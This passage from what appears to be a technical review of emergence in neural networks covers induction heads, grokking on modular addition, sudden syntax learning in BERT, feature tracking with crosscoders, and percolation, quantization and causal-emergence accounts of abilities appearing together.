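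Şahin and colleagues then gave the models 34 tasks in which the model has to supply the answer itself, such as completing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". Average accuracy was 19.5% for the new model and 20.6% for the ordinary one. In some tasks, however, the right answer also appeared among the examples in the prompt. When the researchers prevented this, the new model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time in training, so it did not depend on the usual jump in copying.

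The same study casts doubt on the standard measure of in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues used. The ordinary model showed the usual sudden improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens, but not when the researchers counted only tokens that copying could not predict. On those tokens, the two models' scores did not differ significantly. The standard measure therefore mostly reflects copying, at least during the jump.

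This largely resolves an apparent conflict with Chen and colleagues, who found that strengthening induction heads raised the in-context learning score and weakening them lowered it. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. But they used almost the same score, so their experiment mainly shows that induction heads cause copying. They also cite a study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing induction heads from trained models made them worse at learning tasks from a few examples. That study is more relevant, but it shows only that those trained models relied on the heads, and a model that had developed without them might have learned to do the same thing another way.

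Function-vector heads are good candidates for that role. They carry information about which task a prompt's examples demonstrate, and Şahin and colleagues cite evidence that they matter more than induction heads for performance on such tasks. Function-vector heads still developed when copying was suppressed, and they remained important for the tasks with new answers. Some of them may start out as induction heads in ordinary training, though the evidence is only correlational.

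These results are limited evidence about the more demanding in-context learning of current systems, because the models got only about 4–6% of word translations right. The main comparison used one training run of each kind, although two further runs and a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters gave similar results. Some matching survived, and it may take little training to produce. Inserting a trained layer containing previous-token heads into a network with random weights raised the best matching score among the later heads from 0.076 to 0.122.

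Continuing a repeated sequence is a much narrower ability than in-context learning, but there is a strong case for calling it emergent under an internal criterion. Researchers can identify the variable that matters, the identity of the preceding token, and the rule that uses it works on random sequences unlike anything in the training text. The ability would count as emergent under Wei and colleagues' definition only in a comparison between one-layer models and deeper ones. Even the 14-million-parameter Pythia model forms induction heads, and Olsson and colleagues found roughly the same in-context learning score in models of very different sizes. So although the formation of induction heads is the best-understood sudden change inside language models, it can't explain why some abilities appear only in the largest ones.

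## Are grokking and syntax learning as sudden inside the network as in the scores?

Grokking is much less sudden inside the network than in the scores, but syntax learning can be abrupt in both. In the best-known study of grokking, a small transformer developed a general method of addition over thousands of passes through its training data before its accuracy on new sums jumped. In a study of syntax, attention heads began to follow grammatical relations within a short stretch of training, and scores on a grammar test rose soon afterwards.

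### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They gave it 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training sum right but did poorly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

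Researchers worked out from the weights and activations that the trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. In addition modulo 5, for example, each number sits 72° further round than the last, so 4 is at 288° and 3 is at 216°. These add up to 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 2. Dropping the full turn is equivalent to subtracting 5 from 4 + 3 = 7, which also gives 2.

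In general, a number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, p is the modulus, and the frequency k is how many times the p numbers wind round the circle. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

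A single frequency barely separates the right answer from the closest wrong ones. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answer is about 3° away and scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. In the modulo 5 example with k = 1, the right answer, 2, scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.31, and 0 and 4 score −0.81. With k = 2, the two pairs of wrong answers swap scores, so the scores for both frequencies add up to 2 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

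The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Removing any of the five frequencies from the network's output increased the loss a lot, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the output with a weighted sum of five cosines, the loss on new sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula performs slightly better than the network it describes, and the remaining detail in the weights is mostly noise. The formula is very close to the effective theory that Krakauer and colleagues ask for. Their worry about knowledge that enters from outside hardly applies, since the network was trained only on sums and can't have copied the method from a textbook.

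*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies the same circular solution in two-layer networks without attention. It attributes the dominance of particular frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

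### The circuit grows before accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it at earlier points in training. They used two progress measures, which are quantities that change steadily while the visible score is still flat. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in its output, so it measures how well the circuit works alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed, so it measures how well the network can do by memorisation.

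| Stage | Epochs | Loss on new sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

During the middle stage, the ordinary scores don't show the change. The network still gets the training sums right, but it relies less and less on stored answers. It still fails on new sums because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, the memorised solution adds noise that obscures the general one. Accuracy on new sums jumps when the general solution becomes strong enough to rival the memorised one and the noise starts to disappear.

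Weight decay probably drives both changes. The finished circuit gets the sums right with smaller weights than memorisation requires, so shrinking the memorised part reduces the weight-decay penalty with little effect on accuracy. The networks did not grok without some form of regularisation, as in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments.

The same idea implies that the amount of data should matter. Memorising more sums takes more weight, whereas the circuit needs the same amount however many sums there are. On a small enough training set, memorisation should therefore need less weight than the circuit, and a network that has already grokked should lose its general solution if it continues training on such a set. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Varma and colleagues predicted this "ungrokking" and then observed it.

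However, some changes inside the network were less gradual. The weights became concentrated on a few frequencies mainly during cleanup, when their total size also fell most sharply. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* emphasises this kind of change, describing grokking as a discontinuous leap to a simpler, more modular network and denying that generalisation is acquired incrementally. The two accounts disagree partly because they track different quantities. Restricted loss shows a circuit growing over thousands of epochs, while a measure of simplicity mostly reflects the removal of everything else.

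Physicists' terms don't settle the question either. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that studies treating grokking as a phase transition have not agreed on one account, and that some researchers instead compare it to the relaxation of glass, which can drift slowly towards a more stable arrangement without changing phase.

### Syntax in a masked language model

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a more abrupt internal change in BERT, a masked language model. During training, BERT learns to predict the hidden 15% of tokens in a text from the words on both sides.

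In the phrase "builds ugly nests", grammar links "nests" to "builds", as its object, and to "ugly", which describes it. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in such links. Chen and colleagues measured how often the best heads picked out the linked word. They also tested the model on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, so guessing scores 50%.

In all three training runs, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attention measure spiked at the start of this drop and then levelled off. While the loss was still falling, accuracy on BLiMP began a sharp rise of its own. Chen and colleagues dated each change by finding the step t that maximises

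[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)],

where f is the measure in question and Δ is a fixed interval, such as 5,000 steps. This is the point where the slope increases most. Even a smooth curve has such a point, so the formula can date a change but can't show that it was sudden. Better evidence is that the jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of training time.

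One measure of the model's complexity, the intrinsic dimension of its representations, dropped steeply just before the attention pattern appeared. It then increased until the grammar scores began to rise sharply.

### Suppressing and delaying the structure

To test whether grammatical ability depends on this attention pattern, Chen and colleagues changed the loss. For each pair of grammatically linked words, they added λ times the highest attention weight between them. A positive λ penalises attention between linked words, and a negative one rewards it. These were the results after 100,000 steps:

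| Attention between linked words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.77 | 74% |
| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalty for first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Under a constant penalty, neither the spike in attention nor the sharp rise in grammar scores clearly appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar, which is a little strong. The penalized model still reached 67% accuracy, 17 points above chance, compared with 24 points for ordinary training, so it must have found other ways to get much of the grammar right. The penalty could also have harmed the model directly, since grammatically linked words are often useful for predicting each other.

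More of the structure did not produce better grammar. Rewarding it throughout training left accuracy on BLiMP unchanged and made the loss much worse, and among ordinary runs with different random seeds, the attention measure did not correlate with ability. The model may need only a certain amount of this structure, since grammar scores in the rewarded runs began their sharp rise before the attention measure had levelled off.

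The effect of the penalty depended on its timing. When BERT could not rely on grammatical links, its loss dropped suddenly at around step 6,000, which suggests that it had found an alternative strategy. Chen and colleagues think this strategy may treat the text more like an unordered collection of words. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, the grammatical structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better at step 100,000, though this advantage was no longer significant after longer training. When they waited until the alternative strategy was in place, the spike in attention became smaller and later, and eventually disappeared. Lifting the penalty during the switch to the alternative strategy had the worst effect, producing a worse model on every measure.

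An experiment on a finished network could not have revealed this competition. As with induction heads, removing a head after training shows only whether the finished network relies on it.

### Features in larger models

More recent studies have tracked features during the training of models with about a billion parameters or more. A feature here is a direction in the activations that responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Activations at different checkpoints may encode the same thing differently, so many of these studies use a crosscoder, a separate network that learns one shared list of features for several checkpoints.

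In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied how three models learn to make verbs agree with their subjects. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then stayed stable until the end of training. The researchers estimated how much each feature contributed to the right answer at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. A feature for the word ending "-ans", as in "vans", had 53% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens and 15% at 286 billion. A feature for prepositions had 99% of its total effect at 286 billion.

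The features that supported agreement kept changing long after the score had levelled off. This also happened in BLOOM, a multilingual model. Its scores were about the same after 55 billion and 341 billion training tokens, but by the later checkpoint it used many more of the same features for agreement across English, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Bayazit and colleagues included only three checkpoints in each comparison, so they can't show whether the late changes were gradual or came in bursts. They also estimated each feature's effect from gradients rather than by removing the feature.

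Some studies report clearer starting points. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training and that more complex ones appear later. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report thresholds in both training time and model size for features that correspond to particular subjects.

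The method may create some of these patterns. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applied a crosscoder to the weights that turn Pythia-1B's activations into token scores, and 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed. When the researchers fitted a new crosscoder without the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%. The shorter time range can't explain the drop, because the original features still gave 25% when measured over only the later steps. The model was the same in both cases, so the apparent turnover depended on how the researchers constructed the set of features.

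This problem affects circuit studies less, but they often have few checkpoints. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tested OLMo-2 models on prompts that assign labels to items. The 1-billion-parameter model could copy a repeated label by 21 billion training tokens, the earliest checkpoint tested. Later, between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens, it learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated, and the share of such prompts on which it wrongly gave one fell from 60% to 13%. It never learned to choose a label by the class of the item, though the 7-billion-parameter model did so with 67% accuracy by 630 billion tokens. This is good evidence that parts of a circuit can form at different times, but with over 500 billion tokens between checkpoints, the change could have been sudden or very slow.

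The same structure can also form at different speeds in different models. Xu found that attention sinks spread gradually in Pythia 1B, from 11% of heads at 6 billion tokens to 30% at 21 billion and 58% at 300 billion. In OLMo, most of the rise happened between two neighbouring checkpoints, which makes it look like a sharp transition, but those checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training run.

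### What an internal definition has to specify

A definition of emergence that requires new internal structure must also specify whether that structure has to form suddenly. If it does, the syntax study is a good example, but grokking is a doubtful one because its circuit grew over 8,000 epochs. If the structure only has to exist and explain the ability, grokking is one of the clearest examples.

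The second option is more sensible. The network that learned modular addition has a compact mechanism that researchers can state in a few lines, and it would be odd to disqualify the mechanism for developing slowly. Krakauer and colleagues' criterion already allows gradual change. A definition that requires suddenness needs to specify which internal quantity has to change, and over what fraction of training. Otherwise the metric objection applies to internal measurements too, because researchers could make the same network look abrupt or gradual by choosing between restricted loss and the sparsity of its weights.

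A definition should also allow the mechanism and the score to change at different times. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another case in which circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before performance rapidly improved.

### Repeated data and pretraining

Grokking's three stages may not carry over to pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, because they depend on a small, fixed dataset. By the end of cleanup, the network in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment had trained on the same 3,800 or so sums 14,000 times. A language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so it has much less opportunity to memorise everything before learning a rule. Lubana and colleagues similarly note that training examples rarely repeat in their own experiments, so there is no real distinction between training and test data, and an explanation that begins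 with perfect memorisation is unlikely to apply.

When Nanda and colleagues trained their networks on enough of the possible sums, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still fell sharply after a number of epochs. The long delay therefore comes from having too little data, while a sudden improvement can happen even when there is enough. The removal of memorised answers can't fully explain that improvement, and something like the interaction between the parts of an induction circuit may explain it better.

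*Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that grokking could become more relevant as developers run out of high-quality human text, since further training on the same data might eventually improve generalisation. This could take an impractical amount of compute. Ten thousand passes through 1 trillion tokens would be about 2,000 times as much training as OLMoE received, although real text might need far fewer passes than modular addition did.

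Grokking is more plausible for narrow subjects within pretraining. There are only 100 ordered pairs of single digits, for instance, so the same sums will appear many times in the training data even if no page is repeated. A model could memorise them first and learn a general method later. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that general-purpose language models have displayed behaviour conceptually similar to grokking, but that no study has yet shown that the quantitative results on grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining.

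## Why can learning one structure make several abilities appear at once?

Several abilities can appear at once if they all depend on the same structure, because none of them can develop until the model learns it. For example, a network that hasn't learned grammar will fail both at putting jumbled words in order and at writing a sentence around two given words. Learning grammar removes an obstacle to both. Lubana and colleagues built a definition of emergence around this idea and tested it on small transformers.

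### Three conditions

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if three things happen as data, computation or model size increases:

1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that requires the ability.
2. Several tasks show nonlinear improvement at the same time.
3. The network learns a structure underlying the data that is instrumental to the ability, and the ability's nonlinear progress correlates directly with the learning of that structure.

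The second condition has no counterpart in Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell's criterion, and it excludes some good cases, such as the network that learned modular addition, which had only one task. The definition is more permissive than their criterion in one respect, because the structure doesn't have to be a compressed summary. Lubana and colleagues deliberately don't define "structure" formally, and their examples range from a pair of attention heads to the syntax of a language.

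"Nonlinear" is also a loose requirement, because it depends on the scale of the axis. If accuracy rises by five points with every doubling of the data, the plot is a straight line when the data axis is logarithmic and a curve when it is linear.

The third condition is about something the network has learned, but the main evidence for it in the experiment is the network's output. The order parameter for grammar, for instance, is the share of generated sentences that a parser accepts. The researchers also recorded attention patterns, which had become sparse by about the time the network had learned the grammar.

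### An artificial language with two kinds of rule

The training data came from an artificial language with two sets of rules. Its grammar determines the order of elements such as subjects, verbs and adjectives, and its type constraints determine which words can go together. In English, a comparable constraint would allow a telephone to ring but not to walk.

The language has 900 entities, which act as nouns, and 18,000 properties. Both are divided equally among ten classes, so each class has its own 90 entities and 1,800 properties. In training, each entity appears with only a random 15% of the properties in its class. Some sentences are descriptive, like "The fire was large", and others are relative, with a verb connecting a subject to an object.

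Lubana and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks. In 80% of the training examples, the task was to write any valid sentence. In another 10% it was to unscramble a sentence, and in the remaining 10% it was to write a sentence containing given words. They generated new sentences at every training step.

The network learned the grammar within about 100 iterations. It also began to put more words in the right place when unscrambling, though it still did poorly on the task as a whole. At about 1,000 iterations it learned the relative constraints, and the share of its sentences with a compatible subject, verb and object rose from almost zero to almost 100%. Soon afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on writing with given words rose suddenly, mostly because of relative sentences. The loss and the error on measures that give partial credit also dropped, so all-or-nothing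 scoring can't explain the change.

Descriptive constraints took much longer to learn. For thousands of iterations, only slightly more than 10% of the network's descriptive sentences were valid, about what it would get by choosing one of the ten classes at random. The share then rose roughly with the logarithm of training time and reached 30–35%. After a short delay, the network also began to improve at unscrambling descriptive sentences.

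Lubana and colleagues argue that this late climb required generalisation, because they estimate that memorised pairs would have scored only about 15% at that point. The estimate is questionable, since a network that only repeated training pairs would never write an invalid sentence. A different test is more convincing, because the trained network assigned sentences with valid but unseen pairs almost as high a probability as sentences with familiar pairs, and a much lower probability to sentences that broke the type constraints.

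The researchers also varied the number of descriptive properties. With more properties, the network learned descriptive constraints later, but the timing for grammar and relative constraints did not change. This is better evidence than a correlation in time because it shows that changing one structure in the data affects when the network learns the abilities that depend on that structure, without affecting the others.

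### How scattered pairs join up

Lubana and colleagues explain the late improvement using percolation theory, which studies when randomly placed links join into a large connected cluster. Each entity and each property can be drawn as a dot, with a line, or edge, between any two that have appeared together. If the training text includes statements that a man walks, that a man is tall and that a lawyer walks, but none that a lawyer is tall, a path still leads from "lawyer" to "walks" to "man" to "tall". A network that can use such paths could infer that lawyers can be tall.

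Let D be a table with a 1 for every entity and property seen together and a 0 for every other pair. The table

(DDᵀ)ⁿD

then has a nonzero entry only for pairs that a path of at most 2n + 1 edges can connect. The lawyer example needs three edges, so n = 1. If no path connects two dots, no value of n will help.

The point at which long paths become common follows from a short calculation. Let |E| be the number of entities, |K| the number of properties, and p the probability that any given edge is present. An entity reached along one edge leads to about p|K| further properties, and each of those leads to about p|E| further entities. Every round trip therefore multiplies the number of newly reached entities by about

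p²|E||K|.

If this product is below 1, paths soon end and the graph consists of small fragments. If it is above 1, paths keep spreading until they reach a substantial part of the graph. The threshold is therefore p = 1/√(|E||K|). There are |E||K| possible edges, so the expected number of edges at the threshold is √(|E||K|).

A class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties has 162,000 possible pairs, and its threshold is about 402 edges, or 0.25% of the possible pairs. With twice that many edges, the largest cluster would typically contain about 95% of the entities and 35% of the properties. The network could then infer tens of thousands of valid pairs from about 800 observed ones. With four times as many properties (7,200), the class would have 648,000 possible pairs, but the threshold would only double, to about 805 edges.

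The theory predicts that the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumps. Just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to how far p exceeds it. This fits the results for descriptive constraints, where the score changed slope and then climbed gradually.

### How well the prediction held up

If the number of edges grows in proportion to training time and the number of entities is fixed, generalisation should begin at a time proportional to √|K|. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. They then divided the training time by different powers of |K| and looked for the power at which the curves' transition points lined up.

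For descriptive constraints the power was 0.5, as predicted, which means that learning took about 1.6 times as long at one end of the range as at the other. A network that had to learn a fixed share of the pairs one by one would have taken about 2.6 times as long, so the result counts against simple memorisation. But the range is narrow, and the theory's order parameter, the size of the largest cluster, is hard to measure in a network. The researchers used substitutes such as the probability of a valid property, and note that some may also need rescaling on the vertical axis.

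For unscrambling descriptive sentences, the power was 1.5, a delay of about 4.2 times over the same range. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, this power rose to nearly 2, while the power for descriptive constraints stayed at 0.5. They have no explanation for this but suspect an interaction with the circuit that does the unscrambling. In support of this, the rank that the network gave to valid properties approximately followed the power of 0.5 even within the unscrambling task. The network therefore seems to learn the classes at the expected time but to need something else before it can use them.

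Unscrambling is the sort of narrow ability people usually call emergent, but the percolation account predicts only when the underlying structure forms, not when this ability follows. The structure may be necessary for the ability, but it is clearly not sufficient. The two onset times scale with the number of properties to the powers of 0.5 and 1.5, so doubling that number doubles the ratio between them.

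The account also gets the absolute timing wrong. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive and each iteration uses 128 sentences, so a class gains roughly three observed pairs per iteration. At that rate it should reach 402 edges after about 130 iterations, but the network began to generalise only after thousands. Perhaps a pair has to appear several times before the network learns it. Lubana and colleagues assume at least four appearances in their estimate for memorisation, and using that figure here would put the threshold at around 7,000 iterations, which is about right. However, repeats of the same pair become rarer as the number of pairs grows, so this change would also raise the predicted power of |K| from 0.5 to nearly 0.9, which no longer matches the observed power.

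Ordinary language would be even harder to describe this way because its classes share properties. No two classes in the experiment do, but in English both people and buildings can be tall. That one shared word would connect the two classes, and a network that relied on connection alone would treat "buildings can walk" as valid. To avoid this error, it would have to distinguish communities, which are groups with much denser links within them than between them. Lubana and colleagues point out that the threshold for detecting communities scales in the same way as the percolation threshold, but they did not test a language with overlapping classes.

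In the general formula, the threshold depends on how unevenly the edges are distributed. A few common words that combine with nearly everything can lower it a great deal, so in real text much of the graph might be connected almost from the start, with no clear transition to observe.

### Abilities that need every component

A shared structure can also be one component of many tasks. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained image-generating diffusion models on pictures of a circle or a triangle, either red or blue and either large or small. The training data included four of the eight combinations, and the researchers tested whether the models could produce the other four.

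The models learned rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data. After about 20 passes, they could make untrained combinations that differed from a training picture in only one attribute. Small blue triangles, which differed in two attributes, appeared suddenly at around 40 passes. Colour was the obstacle, because most of the training pictures were red and the models kept producing red shapes.

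The score was the product of three probabilities, one each for the right shape, colour and size. If these are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. Raising the second to 0.9 increases the product ninefold, to 0.73, but the average only to 0.90. Okawa and colleagues likewise found that the product jumped while the average rose much more smoothly.

This resembles the metric objection, since the multiplication happens in the score. But the product is arguably the better measure here, because a small red triangle is the wrong picture. The result shows only that a task can depend on its slowest component, not that anything changed suddenly inside the network.

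Okawa and colleagues also give a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n basic skills, and each has a probability p of being learned at every step, independently of the others. If skills are never forgotten, the probability that the network has all of them by step t is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, P passes 50% after about 69 steps for one skill, 270 for ten and 495 for a hundred. The time grows only with the logarithm of n, so tasks that need many skills don't lag very far behind tasks that need ten.

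The formula also suggests how a single skill could produce many abilities. Nine basic skills have 511 possible combinations of one or more, and a tenth raises the total to 1,023. If the tenth is learned last, 512 combinations become possible at once. A network may also need to learn how to combine the skills, which the formula leaves out. Okawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of faces and found broadly the same order of learning, except that the network learned one untrained combination before some of the trained ones. They attribute this to an imbalance between men and women in the data.

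### Separately learned units

In Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, many small jumps add up to a smooth overall curve. They hypothesise that networks learn in indivisible units called quanta, such as a fact or a short algorithm. Each unit is either learned or not, and the network learns the most frequently used ones first. The kth most common unit helps with a share of the data

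pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1),

where α is a positive constant. After the network has learned n units, only the rest still cost it anything, and adding up their shares gives an excess loss proportional to n^−α. This is a power law like the ones developers observe. With α = 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured across six sizes of Pythia, doubling the number of learned units removes only about 6% of the remaining excess loss.

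They demonstrated the mechanism on a task made of 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network receives 100 random bits and must output whether the number of ones in three particular positions is odd or even. A separate code indicates which subtask applies, and some subtasks are much more common than others. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly.

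It is much less certain that language models learn this way. Michaud and colleagues found that loss on some tokens fell at one particular model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting a token in the larger group draws on several units. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it fits both a sharp curve, from one unit, and a gradual curve, from many. They acknowledge that smooth learning might be the simpler explanation.

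They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's weights would change to predict each one better, and treated the groups as candidate units. The group sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the theory's prediction of −1.08. The two values agree within the stated uncertainty of at least 0.2, but a wide range of other slopes would too.

The basic form of this model does not explain why several abilities would appear together. Michaud and colleagues treat the units as independent, so two abilities appear at the same time only if they use the same unit or their units are about equally common.

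Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out the timing for the same kind of task. They represent the strength of skill k as a product of two learned numbers, so that growth in one speeds up growth in the other, much as the parts of an induction circuit do. If R is the skill's current strength, R₀ its starting strength and S its full strength, then after training time T

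R/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R₀ − 1) e^(−2ηB²SPT)).

Here η is the learning rate, P is how often the skill occurs in the data, and B is a constant that accounts for the time a real network needs to learn which bits are relevant. The curve is S-shaped. Because P multiplies T, a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

Nam and colleagues chose B by fitting the formula to a network trained on one skill, then used the formula to predict how another network would learn five skills. They predicted that the second skill would take about three times as long to learn as the first, and the fifth about 13 times as long. The predictions matched the network well, and the same approach worked when they varied the amount of data or the network's width. The percolation account has not had a success this precise. But each skill has its own inputs, and the equations treat the skills as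 completely separate, so learning one can't help with another. The model therefore explains why a skill is learned suddenly, but not why several abilities would appear together.

### Units that depend on one another

Recent work has added dependencies. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, propose that the time needed to learn a unit q is

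T ∝ κ/p,

where p is the share of examples that need the unit and κ is how hard it is to learn given what the network already knows. A network might find it very hard to learn x⁸ directly, for instance, but much easier once it can square a number, because it can then square three times in a row. Learning one unit reduces κ for others, and some units can't be learned at all before their prerequisites.

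Minniti and colleagues tested this on tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. With 64 unrelated tasks, the network generally learned the more common ones first (a rank correlation of −0.80 between a task's frequency and the time it was learned). They then built 32 tasks that each combined a private component with a component shared by all 32. The answer was 0 if both components were 1, and 1 otherwise. A network that knows only the private component can be sure of the answer when that component is 0 but has to guess when it is 1, so its uncertainty should average half a bit. In the task they examined most closely, the loss levelled off near half a bit, then fell sharply when the network learned the shared component.

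This is the clearest small-scale example of how one structure can complete many tasks.

However, networks trained on the same tasks don't always learn the same shared structure. In another experiment, some tasks could be solved by building on the answer to a simpler one. When the harder tasks appeared only 1.1 times as often as the simpler ones, the network learned the simpler ones first. When they appeared 5 times as often, it learned most of the harder ones first, apparently by direct shortcuts. Whether abilities appear together therefore depends on the training data and on what the tasks have in common.

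*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares Michaud and colleagues' model of independent units with a "domino" model, in which finishing one skill sets off the learning of the next. In the domino model, the loss falls with the same exponent for parameters and for training steps. In Michaud and colleagues' model, the exponent for steps is α/(α + 1), which is smaller than the exponent for parameters, α. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports that published results seem closer to the domino prediction, but does not claim that the domino model is a full description. For language models, the difference may be too small to be useful. At the value of α measured in Pythia, the exponent for steps would be 0.083 in the domino model and 0.077 in Michaud and colleagues' model.

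A rival explanation from Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, involves no shared component at all. Yang attaches a simple clustering model to a network's activations and asks when its cluster centres will separate. At first they all sit at the average activation. They become unstable there when the clustering model's precision, which is one divided by the variance it assumes within each cluster, passes

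β = 1/λ,

where λ is the variance of the activations along their most variable direction. All the ways of separating the centres become unstable at the same moment, so many features should start to form together.

Yang tested a consequence of this in sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, trained on a fixed Pythia model. The features that responded most consistently to one part of speech after 5% of the autoencoders' training usually remained among the most consistent at the end. This is evidence that features get their roles early, but these features formed in the autoencoders while the language model stayed the same. The threshold is also a poor guide to when an ability appears. In a network that grokked modular arithmetic, the activations crossed the threshold within about 40 steps, thousands of steps before accuracy on new sums improved.

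### Evidence that would separate the mechanisms

The accounts differ in what they say about timing and about which abilities should coincide.

| Account | What determines the time of onset | What should appear together |
|---|---|---|
| Percolation (Lubana and colleagues) | The square root of the number of possible pairs | Inferences about the same class |
| Multiplying skills (Okawa and colleagues) | The slowest component | Tasks that lack the same component |
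| Independent units (Michaud and colleagues, Nam and colleagues) | How common the unit is | Only tasks with the same or equally common units |
| Dependent units (Minniti and colleagues) | How common the unit is and how hard it is given earlier ones | Tasks that lack the same prerequisite |

A benchmark curve for one ability can't distinguish between the four possible causes, since each can produce a sharp rise. Changing the training data would be more informative. If two tasks share a structure, adding examples of the first should make the model learn the second earlier, even though the examples of the second stay the same. If the tasks depend on independent units, the added examples should not change when the model learns the second.

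Suppose an experimenter divides a class into two halves and never pairs an entity from one half with a property from the other. The network would train on as many pairs as before, but percolation predicts that it would never generalise between the halves, because no path would connect them. Adding a few pairs that link the halves should then have a disproportionately large effect. An account based only on how often each word occurs would predict no such effect.

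Abilities that seem separate can appear together without sharing a structure, if they have the same kind of bottleneck and a method relieves it for all of them. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depended on three input bits. The loss fell in sudden drops, and the one they examined in detail came as two attention heads together learned which inputs mattered for a single output. Networks with different random seeds learned the outputs in different orders, as one would expect if the outputs were separate units. When the researchers biased attention towards the right inputs, the network learned the whole task smoothly and almost at once.

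The differences between seeds that Baherwani and colleagues found in Pythia make it possible to test this in language models too. If two abilities rely on one structure, a seed that delays the first should also delay the second, even among models of the same size. Ten seeds per size are enough to detect only a strong relationship, and seeds that slow learning in general could produce a weaker one even if the abilities share no structure. A control ability that doesn't use the structure would help rule that out.

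## How do information measures test whether a whole exceeds its parts?

Information measures test whether a summary of the whole system predicts its future better than the system's details or separate parts do. Researchers can calculate them without knowing which structure to look for, whereas Lubana and colleagues had to design their order parameters around known rules. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes two leading theories, both called "causal emergence". The neuroscientist Erik Hoel asks whether merging a system's states makes its causes and effects more certain. Fernando Rosas and colleagues ask whether the parts together carry information that none of them carries alone. The two theories can disagree about the same system.

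### Effective information

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi based their 2013 theory on effective information, which measures how far a system's current state determines its next one. An experimenter puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records what follows. The effective information is the mutual information between the imposed states C and their effects E:

EI = H(E) − H(E|C).

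Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it stays put. If the experimenter sets the system to each state equally often, each state is equally likely to come next, so the entropy of the next state, H(E), is 2 bits. Once the current state is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next state is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, for each of the first three states and zero for the fourth, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, about 0.81 bits.

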